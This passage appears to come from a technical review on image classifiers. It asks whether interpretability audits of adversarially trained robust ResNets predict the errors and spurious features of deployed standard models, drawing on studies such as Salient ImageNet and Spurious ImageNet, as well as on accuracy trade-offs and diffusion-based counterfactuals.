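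The 1.1-point gap in clean accuracy between the first and last of these networks is misleadingly small because the robust network is much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made a broader comparison using 186 robust models from the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024.

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
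| Number of robust models | 98 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 73.12% |
| Mean gap to a standard model of the same or a similar architecture | 7.59 points | 8.52 points |
| Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust models | 93.65% | 77.94% |
| Mean gap between those ten and the best standard model | 5.85 points | 13.06 points |

The gap between similar architectures is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. The gap to the best standard model, which has 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, matters more to a developer who can deploy any model. Neither gap is exact. More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches use a related architecture because Bunzel found no published figure for the same one. On ImageNet, the reference figures for many common architectures come from their original training recipes, although better recipes now exist, so the true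 reduction may be larger.

An adversarially trained model that is nearly as accurate overall as a standard one may still have lost much more accuracy on some classes. Cresswell cites several studies in which adversarial training widened the accuracy gaps between classes.

### A lower bound on disagreement

When one model is right about an image and another is wrong, they have given different answers. If a and b are their accuracies on the same images, then

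a − b = (share only the first gets right) − (share only the second gets right)

If two models have accuracies a and b on the same images, with a greater than b, the first model alone is right on at least a − b of them, so the two must disagree on at least that share. Nourelahi and colleagues tested an older pair of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, where the standard network was 76.15% accurate and the robust one was 56.25% accurate. These two networks must therefore give different answers for at least 19.9% of images.

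The true figure is probably higher. It would equal 19.9% only if the standard network were right wherever the robust one was, and if both made the same mistake whenever both were wrong. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 46.7% of images. The actual share is likely to be lower, because photographs that are difficult for one network tend to be difficult for the other, but the two accuracies alone are consistent with any disagreement rate from 19.9% to 67.6%. Running both networks on the same images would give the actual rate and take little compute.

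A small accuracy gap, however, guarantees very little. The bound for the two artificial classifiers is 4.9%, and they disagree on 5.1% of images even though they use entirely different features. The same reasoning applies to attacked images. AutoAttack finds a change to every test image that fools the standard CIFAR-10 network. If AutoAttack also comes close to the worst case for the top robust network, that network should still classify at least about 73.7% of the images altered to fool the standard one correctly. The two networks would then disagree on at least that share, despite a gap of only 1.1 points on clean images.

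### Ways to reduce the trade-off

Adversarial training reduces accuracy less in larger networks and with smaller perturbation budgets. The figures below show the drop in clean ImageNet accuracy from ℓ2 adversarial training, in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies Moayeri and colleagues list for networks that share a training procedure.

| ℓ2 budget | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
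|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 24.2 | 19.7 | 16.0 |

Robust training with a small budget loses less accuracy partly because the model can keep using fragile evidence. In the artificial dataset, an attack of 0.01 lowers the accuracy of the averaged weak features only to Φ(2), or 97.7%, still above the 95% from x₁, so training against that attack would keep the weak features. A network trained with a small budget may resemble a standard network more closely for the same reason, but it also offers less protection.

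The evidence on additional data is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when the training set was small, particularly on MNIST, but lowered it when the set was large. On the leaderboard, however, WideResNet-28-10 networks improved from 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy with one million synthetic images in 2021 to 92.44% and 67.31% with 20 million in 2023. Some of this gain may have come from better training methods and image generators, and a standard network might also benefit from the extra images.

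Better methods can raise both clean and robust accuracy even without a larger network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested two robust Swin-B transformers of equal size on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The 2022 model classified 75.3% correctly, and 38.8% under AutoAttack, while the 2024 model reached 79.1% and 53.1%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy on smaller images, but these are gains over earlier adversarial training, not over standard training.

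A robust model may close the accuracy gap by finding better robust features, without recovering the fragile ones that standard models continue to use. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile. The two classifiers differ even though robustness doesn't reduce accuracy on that dataset.

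Training on both clean and adversarial images, as in AdvProp, has produced conflicting results. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy still fell. Nourelahi and colleagues, however, report clean accuracies of 77.01% and 77.31% for two AdvProp ResNet-50s, slightly above the standard network's 76.15%. The AdvProp networks' attribution maps were no better than those of the other robust networks. If their robustness holds up under AutoAttack, the AdvProp networks would be the best evidence here that a network can resist attack without losing accuracy.

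Combining two trained networks also narrows the gap. Two entries on RobustBench combine a standard ResNet-152 with a robust network and reach about 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 68% to 70% under attack. Any explanation of such a system has to account for what the standard network contributes, including any fragile evidence.

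## Whether findings from a robust model hold for the deployed standard model

Findings from a robust proxy apply to a standard model only where the two share the pattern in question, and an auditor has to test the standard model to find out whether they do. Three studies have run such tests on ImageNet classifiers. In each, people interpreted features from the last layer before the logits of a robust ResNet-50. The researchers then examined how standard networks behaved when the feature was missing, covered by noise, or present without the object.

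### Predicting a standard network's errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a method for finding the conditions under which a classifier fails. Barlow runs each image through a robust ResNet-50, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and records the activations of the last layer before the logits. For each class, it picks the 20 units that carry the most information about whether the classifier under study gets an image wrong. It then trains a small decision tree on these units to separate the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. To interpret the tree, engineers look at the images that activate each unit most, heatmaps of where the unit responds, and copies of the images altered to raise the unit's activation.

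In one example, the classifier under study was a standard ResNet-50, and the tree for purses used a unit that appears to respond to buckles. The network misclassified 30.9% of all purses, but 41.8% of those that activated the unit weakly. These weakly activating purses accounted for 64.1% of the errors, which implies an error rate of 21.0% for the rest. The results were similar for a unit that appears to respond to dog collars. When the network predicted "Rhodesian Ridgeback", it was wrong 31.8% of the time if the unit's activation was weak and, by the same calculation, 16.3% of the time if it was strong.

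These are correlations. Purses without a visible buckle may also be smaller in the frame or partly hidden, which could be why the network misses them. Singla and colleagues say that when the inspected model isn't robust, the features are attributes of the data and not necessarily part of that model's representation. They leave causal tests to future work.

The robust units also described the robust network's errors better than the standard network's. The researchers counted the classes for which a tree with a single split found a group of images that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above average and contained more than 20% of the errors. With images grouped by true label, the tree succeeded for 97.7% of classes when explaining the robust network and 59.6% when explaining the standard one. With images grouped by predicted label, the shares were 78.7% and 21.1%. Deeper trees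 removed the gap for true labels and narrowed it for predicted labels. Some of the standard network's errors may depend on evidence that the robust units don't represent. But a standard network also makes fewer errors, and a group 10 points above average is harder to find when the average is near zero.

### Adding noise to the regions a robust unit marks

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, went further by altering the images. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units that contributed most to the class's logit in a robust ResNet-50. Crowd workers labelled a unit core if it responded to the object itself, and spurious if it responded to a separate object or the background. They labelled 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit.

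For each unit, the researchers then collected the 65 training images of the class that activated it most. The unit's heatmap served as a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that controlled where they added Gaussian noise z:

x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength of the noise. A second group of workers compared the heatmaps of the most and least strongly activating images in these sets, and agreed that both showed the same thing for 152 of the 160 spurious units.

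A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding the same noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. The robust network was used only to choose the regions. The drops in accuracy were measured on the standard network, so they are evidence about that network even if the robust one classifies images differently.

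The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient, because a class can meet it with one very damaging spurious feature and one unimportant core feature. Four standard networks, including two EfficientNets, lost about as much accuracy overall from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Noise is also an unfamiliar kind of damage, and a larger mask adds more of it. Singla and Feizi repeated the ResNet-50 comparison with similar average amounts of noise and found similar trends.

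### Photographs of the spurious feature alone

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) tested standard networks on real photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object. The paper calls a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a network predict the object's class when the object is absent.

To find candidates, they split each logit of a robust ResNet-50, a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, into parts. For each class, the researchers found the directions along which the weighted activations varied most across its training photographs, then rewrote the logit as

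logit of class k = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

where each α is the contribution of one direction. For "hummingbird", one of these directions corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training photographs. A researcher inspected ten directions per class, using a visualisation that started from a plain grey image, the five training photographs with the largest α, and Grad-CAM maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

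Only the visualisation requires a robust network, since the same search on a standard one would return meaningless noise. The verification doesn't depend on any visualisation or attribution map. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted nine million images from the OpenImages collection by α and looked for photographs that the robust network and three standard ones all assigned to the class, although the object was absent. For the features they illustrate, they found between 77 such photographs ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car", triggered by graffiti). The networks labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

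The team built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the 322 features, with 75 photographs per feature. The score for each class is the probability that a network is more confident in the class for a random photograph of the real object than for a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. A score of 1 means the network is always more confident for the real object. The last column below shows the score after a correction called SpuFix.

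| Network | Training data | Mean score | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The standard networks share these weaknesses to a lesser degree. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduces them further, probably because this larger dataset has separate classes for some of the spurious objects, such as bird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features come mainly from the training set rather than the classifier, which would explain why they transfer.

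The selection of photographs limits what the scores can show. The team kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks assigned it to the class. Three of the four were standard, so each photograph was misclassified by at least one standard network. ViT-B and VOLO-D5 were not used in the selection, so their scores are better evidence of transfer. Sorting the photographs by the robust network's α also favours images that this network misclassifies, so its low score probably exaggerates the difference. The test set shows that many spurious features of a robust network also affect standard ones, but not what share of them do.

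SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the logit. To correct another network, it uses the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with α over the class's training photographs. The standard networks' accuracy barely changed, and their scores improved, but by much less than the robust network's. The correction closed 36% of the robust network's gap to a perfect score, but only 21% of the gap for VOLO-D5 and 6% for ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone. A standard network therefore seems to have a counterpart of the robust network's "bird feeder" direction, but it accounts for only part of the network's dependence on bird feeders.

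### What a clean audit leaves out

The second and third studies used the robust network to decide what to test, then tested the standard network directly. If such a test succeeds, the finding holds for the standard network, however much the two networks differ. If an audit of the robust network finds nothing, there is nothing to test, and any conclusion about the deployed model depends entirely on assuming that it has no harmful features that the robust network lacks. That assumption is weakest for non-robust features, because standard networks use them and adversarial training discourages them.

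Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 30% of deployed models rely on a harmful cue, that a robust proxy also uses the cue in half of these cases, and that an audit finds 80% of the cues the proxy uses. A deployed model with a harmful cue then passes the audit with a probability of 0.6. If models without one always pass, the chance that a model that passed has a harmful cue is

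(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20%

The audit reduced the risk from 30% to 20%. Even a perfect audit of the proxy would reduce it only to 18%, because half of the cues cannot be detected there. An audit of the deployed model that found 80% of the cues would reduce it to 8%.

Audits of robust networks also miss features that those networks use. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the robust network behind *Salient ImageNet*, too, depended on bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and plants for "koala". Singla and Feizi's earlier method had found none of these. For "hummingbird", the five most important units all responded to similar groups of photographs, so inspecting them one by one did not reveal the feeder. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that heatmaps may not reveal signals without a location in the image, such as gender or race.

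### Whether one robust network can stand in for another

An auditor might first ask whether a robust proxy represents other robust models. If every robust network learned the same thing, one careful audit would cover them all. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones et al., 2022) proposed something close to this. It found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had highly similar representations and used similar input features, whereas standard networks did not.

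Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the work with more datasets and measures. Jones and colleagues had mainly used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let R and R′ be tables of two networks' activations, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. CKA is then

‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the representations differ only by rotation, reflection, shift or overall scale. On ImageNet, CKA and three other measures all rose with robustness. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four rose significantly when the networks processed ordinary images.

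As robustness increased, pairs of networks agreed less often in their predictions on ordinary photographs, and their agreement was far below the maximum possible given their accuracies. The final layer, which turns the representation into logits, seems to be part of the cause. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers of the most robust ImageNet networks with new ones and trained these for 30 epochs, the networks agreed more often but became less accurate and less robust.

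Two networks with similar representations can still base their decisions on different evidence. Suppose the last hidden layers of two networks both contain one unit for the cat and one for the litter box, with identical activations on every image. Their CKA similarity would be exactly 1. But if one network computes its "cat" logit from the first unit and the other from the second, an explanation of one network's decision would be wrong for the other. Klabunde and colleagues therefore advise using similarity scores for exploration and confirming any finding with another experiment.

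Agreement between networks on inverted images increased with robustness. An image inverted through one network should contain mainly the features that network uses, so a second network that responds similarly probably uses some of the same features. This gives limited support for generalising from one robust network to another, but not from a robust network to a standard one, because every comparison was between two networks trained with the same perturbation budget.

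*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares standard and adversarially trained networks, using two ResNets and two VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. It measures how far two networks are unaffected by the same changes to an image. Adversarially trained networks shared many of these invariances with one another, even when their architectures differed, but shared fewer with standard networks. Similarity among robust networks is therefore no reason to expect them to resemble the standard network that a developer deploys.

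### Robust gradients inside another model's explanation

Some methods combine the two models in a single explanation, which makes it harder to tell which model's computation the explanation describes. The clearest case is the visual counterfactual, a realistic edit of a photograph that changes the classifier's answer. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) generates these with a diffusion model, using a classifier's gradient to steer it towards a chosen class. With a standard classifier, this produced hardly any visible change, so the method also uses the gradient of a robust classifier.

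Let v be the gradient of the standard classifier being explained and w the gradient of the robust one, both for the target class. Their method, cone projection, uses w if it lies within a fixed angle of v. Otherwise, it moves w to the edge of that cone. For an angle of 30°, the new direction is

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. Augustin and colleagues point out that a small step in the projected direction always raises the standard classifier's probability for the target class. (Strictly, their formula reverses u if the two gradients are more than 120° apart.) This ensures that the edit has an effect on the standard classifier. It does not ensure that the visible part of the edit is what has the effect.

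Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) report in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the robust model confounds the counterfactuals this method generates. The formula suggests a possible reason. When the two gradients are more than 30° apart, the method uses the edge of the cone, and w⊥ supplies a quarter of the direction's squared length. That quarter could account for most of what a person sees, because the rest comes from a gradient that looks like noise.

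Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this by switching off the cone projection. They also included a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing for an edit to explain. The table shows how often the explained network assigned the edited image to the target class, and how often AlexNet, used as an independent check, did so. The figures without projection are derived from the changes listed in the study.

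| Network being explained | Its own answer is the target: with / without projection | AlexNet's answer is the target: with / without projection |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% / 84% | 72% / 72% |
| ConvNeXt-L (standard) | 95% / 83% | 36% / 6% |
| Swin-L (standard) | 90% / 71% | 41% / 11% |
| Random parameters | 0% / 0% | 23% / 4% |

With the projection, AlexNet classified about a fifth of the images as the target class even when the explained network was random, so the target-class features in those images must have come from the robust classifier and the diffusion model. The results for the two standard networks are more troubling in practice. Without the projection, most edits still changed ConvNeXt-L's prediction, but AlexNet rarely predicted the new class. A viewer who sees leopard spots appear on a cheetah could conclude that ConvNeXt-L relies on spots, when a faint pattern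 in the same edit may have changed its prediction.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edited image that the classifier being explained doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all the random network's counterfactuals, but would keep those in which the robust classifier supplies the spots and the standard classifier responds to something else. A stricter check would add only the visible change to the original photograph and test whether the standard classifier's prediction still changes.

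Farid and colleagues avoid using a robust classifier. They divide the image into patches and compare the explained classifier's gradient in each patch with the direction that, according to a diffusion model, makes the image more typical of the target class. If the angle between them is too large, they set the gradient in that patch to zero. The remaining gradients belong to the explained classifier, which is an improvement. But the filter is designed to remove gradients that look adversarial, and these may include real evidence that the classifier uses. A counterfactual made this way can suggest recognisable features to test, but it cannot show that the classifier depends only on such features.

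The same problem arises in other designs. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* attributes the directions of its edits to the robust model, so a separate test would be needed to show that they hold for a different classifier. Researchers can also train a network to produce attributions, using a robust model's maps as targets. This network learns to imitate those maps, so its output describes another classifier only if altering the highlighted pixels changes that classifier's predictions.

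### Planting a cue that only the standard model uses

None of these studies measures how often an audit of a robust proxy misses something. To do that, researchers would have to plant a cue that they know the standard model uses and adversarial training discourages, then count how often auditors who see only the proxy find it.

For example, researchers could add a faint pattern, in which every colour value is either +2/255 or −2/255, to the training images of one class and subtract it from those of another. In an image of 150,528 values, the pattern has an ℓ2 length of about 3.04. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 could turn one class's pattern into the other's, so relying on it would not help a network trained against that attack. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 could almost erase the pattern but not reverse it, so a small trace of it might survive in an ℓ2-trained proxy.

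The researchers would first confirm that the standard network depends on the planted pattern, by swapping the pattern between test images and counting the changed predictions. They would then give the auditors robust proxies trained on the same images. Some proxies should be trained on data with no planted cue, to count false alarms, and others on data with an obvious cue, such as a coloured square, to check that the auditors can find one at all. The experiment would need many different cues, because even if the auditors found none of 20 faint patterns, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

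The linear analysis of adversarial training predicts that auditors would miss patterns well within the perturbation budget. It is less informative about patterns close to that limit, or about whether a proxy's units might still respond to a pattern that does not affect its logits. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test. The random network used by Väth and colleagues checks for the opposite error, in which the robust model introduces content that the classifier being explained does not use.

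### Which model to audit

Deploying the robust model itself would avoid the question of transfer, because the explanation would describe the model that makes the decisions. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that research on interpretability and adversarial attacks is inseparable, partly because more robust networks tend to be more interpretable and vice versa. The result of Ganz and colleagues, who made networks more robust by training their gradients to look meaningful, fits this view. But "interpretable" in such comparisons often means that people find the maps or visualisations easier to read, so a deployed robust model would still need tests of faithfulness. It would also be less accurate on ImageNet than a similar standard architecture, by about 8.5 points on average.

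Klabunde and colleagues suggest that if representations keep converging as robustness increases, researchers might learn something about a whole class of models by studying extremely robust networks. They also caution that these networks could be so inaccurate that they no longer resemble the models people use.

An option that takes less work is to keep the standard model and use a robust one to generate hypotheses, as the three ImageNet studies did. Trained robust networks are publicly available, and 13 hours of inspection produced 322 hypotheses. Most of the remaining work is collecting photographs to test each hypothesis on the deployed model. Engineers seem able to use the results. Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to examine two groups of errors each, and 10 could describe the relevant features in both groups. The practitioners' most common proposal for fixing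 the errors was to collect more data. The classifier they inspected was itself robust, so the exercise doesn't show how well the method works for engineers debugging a standard model.

The third option is to explain the deployed model directly. Casper's argument also supports this, since he also regards adversarial examples as useful tools for interpretation, and an attack on the deployed model reveals changes that model responds to. But the results often look like noise, and making them legible can make them less faithful. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that methods which smooth a network's explanations do so by substituting a surrogate model, which makes the explanations less faithful.

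SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. The result is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose score at each point is the average of the original scores nearby. For the function x + 0.001·sin(1000x), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removes the oscillation almost completely and gives a slope of 1. This slope correctly describes the effect of a large change in x, but doesn't show the rapid changes in slope that an attacker could exploit. The smoothed map in effect also explains a proxy, but this proxy comes from the deployed network itself, and an auditor can measure how often the proxy and the deployed network give different answers.

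Tests that alter the image can be run on the deployed model itself, so they don't need a robust model to stand in for it. Swapping the background, removing an object or showing a feature alone measures the deployed model's response, whatever its gradients look like. Someone has to guess which change to make, and a robust model is a good source of guesses for features that people can recognise. For patterns too faint to see, an auditor has to get the candidates from the deployed model. One way, used by Ilyas and colleagues, is to collect the perturbations that change the model's predictions and check whether a new network trained on them can classify ordinary photographs.
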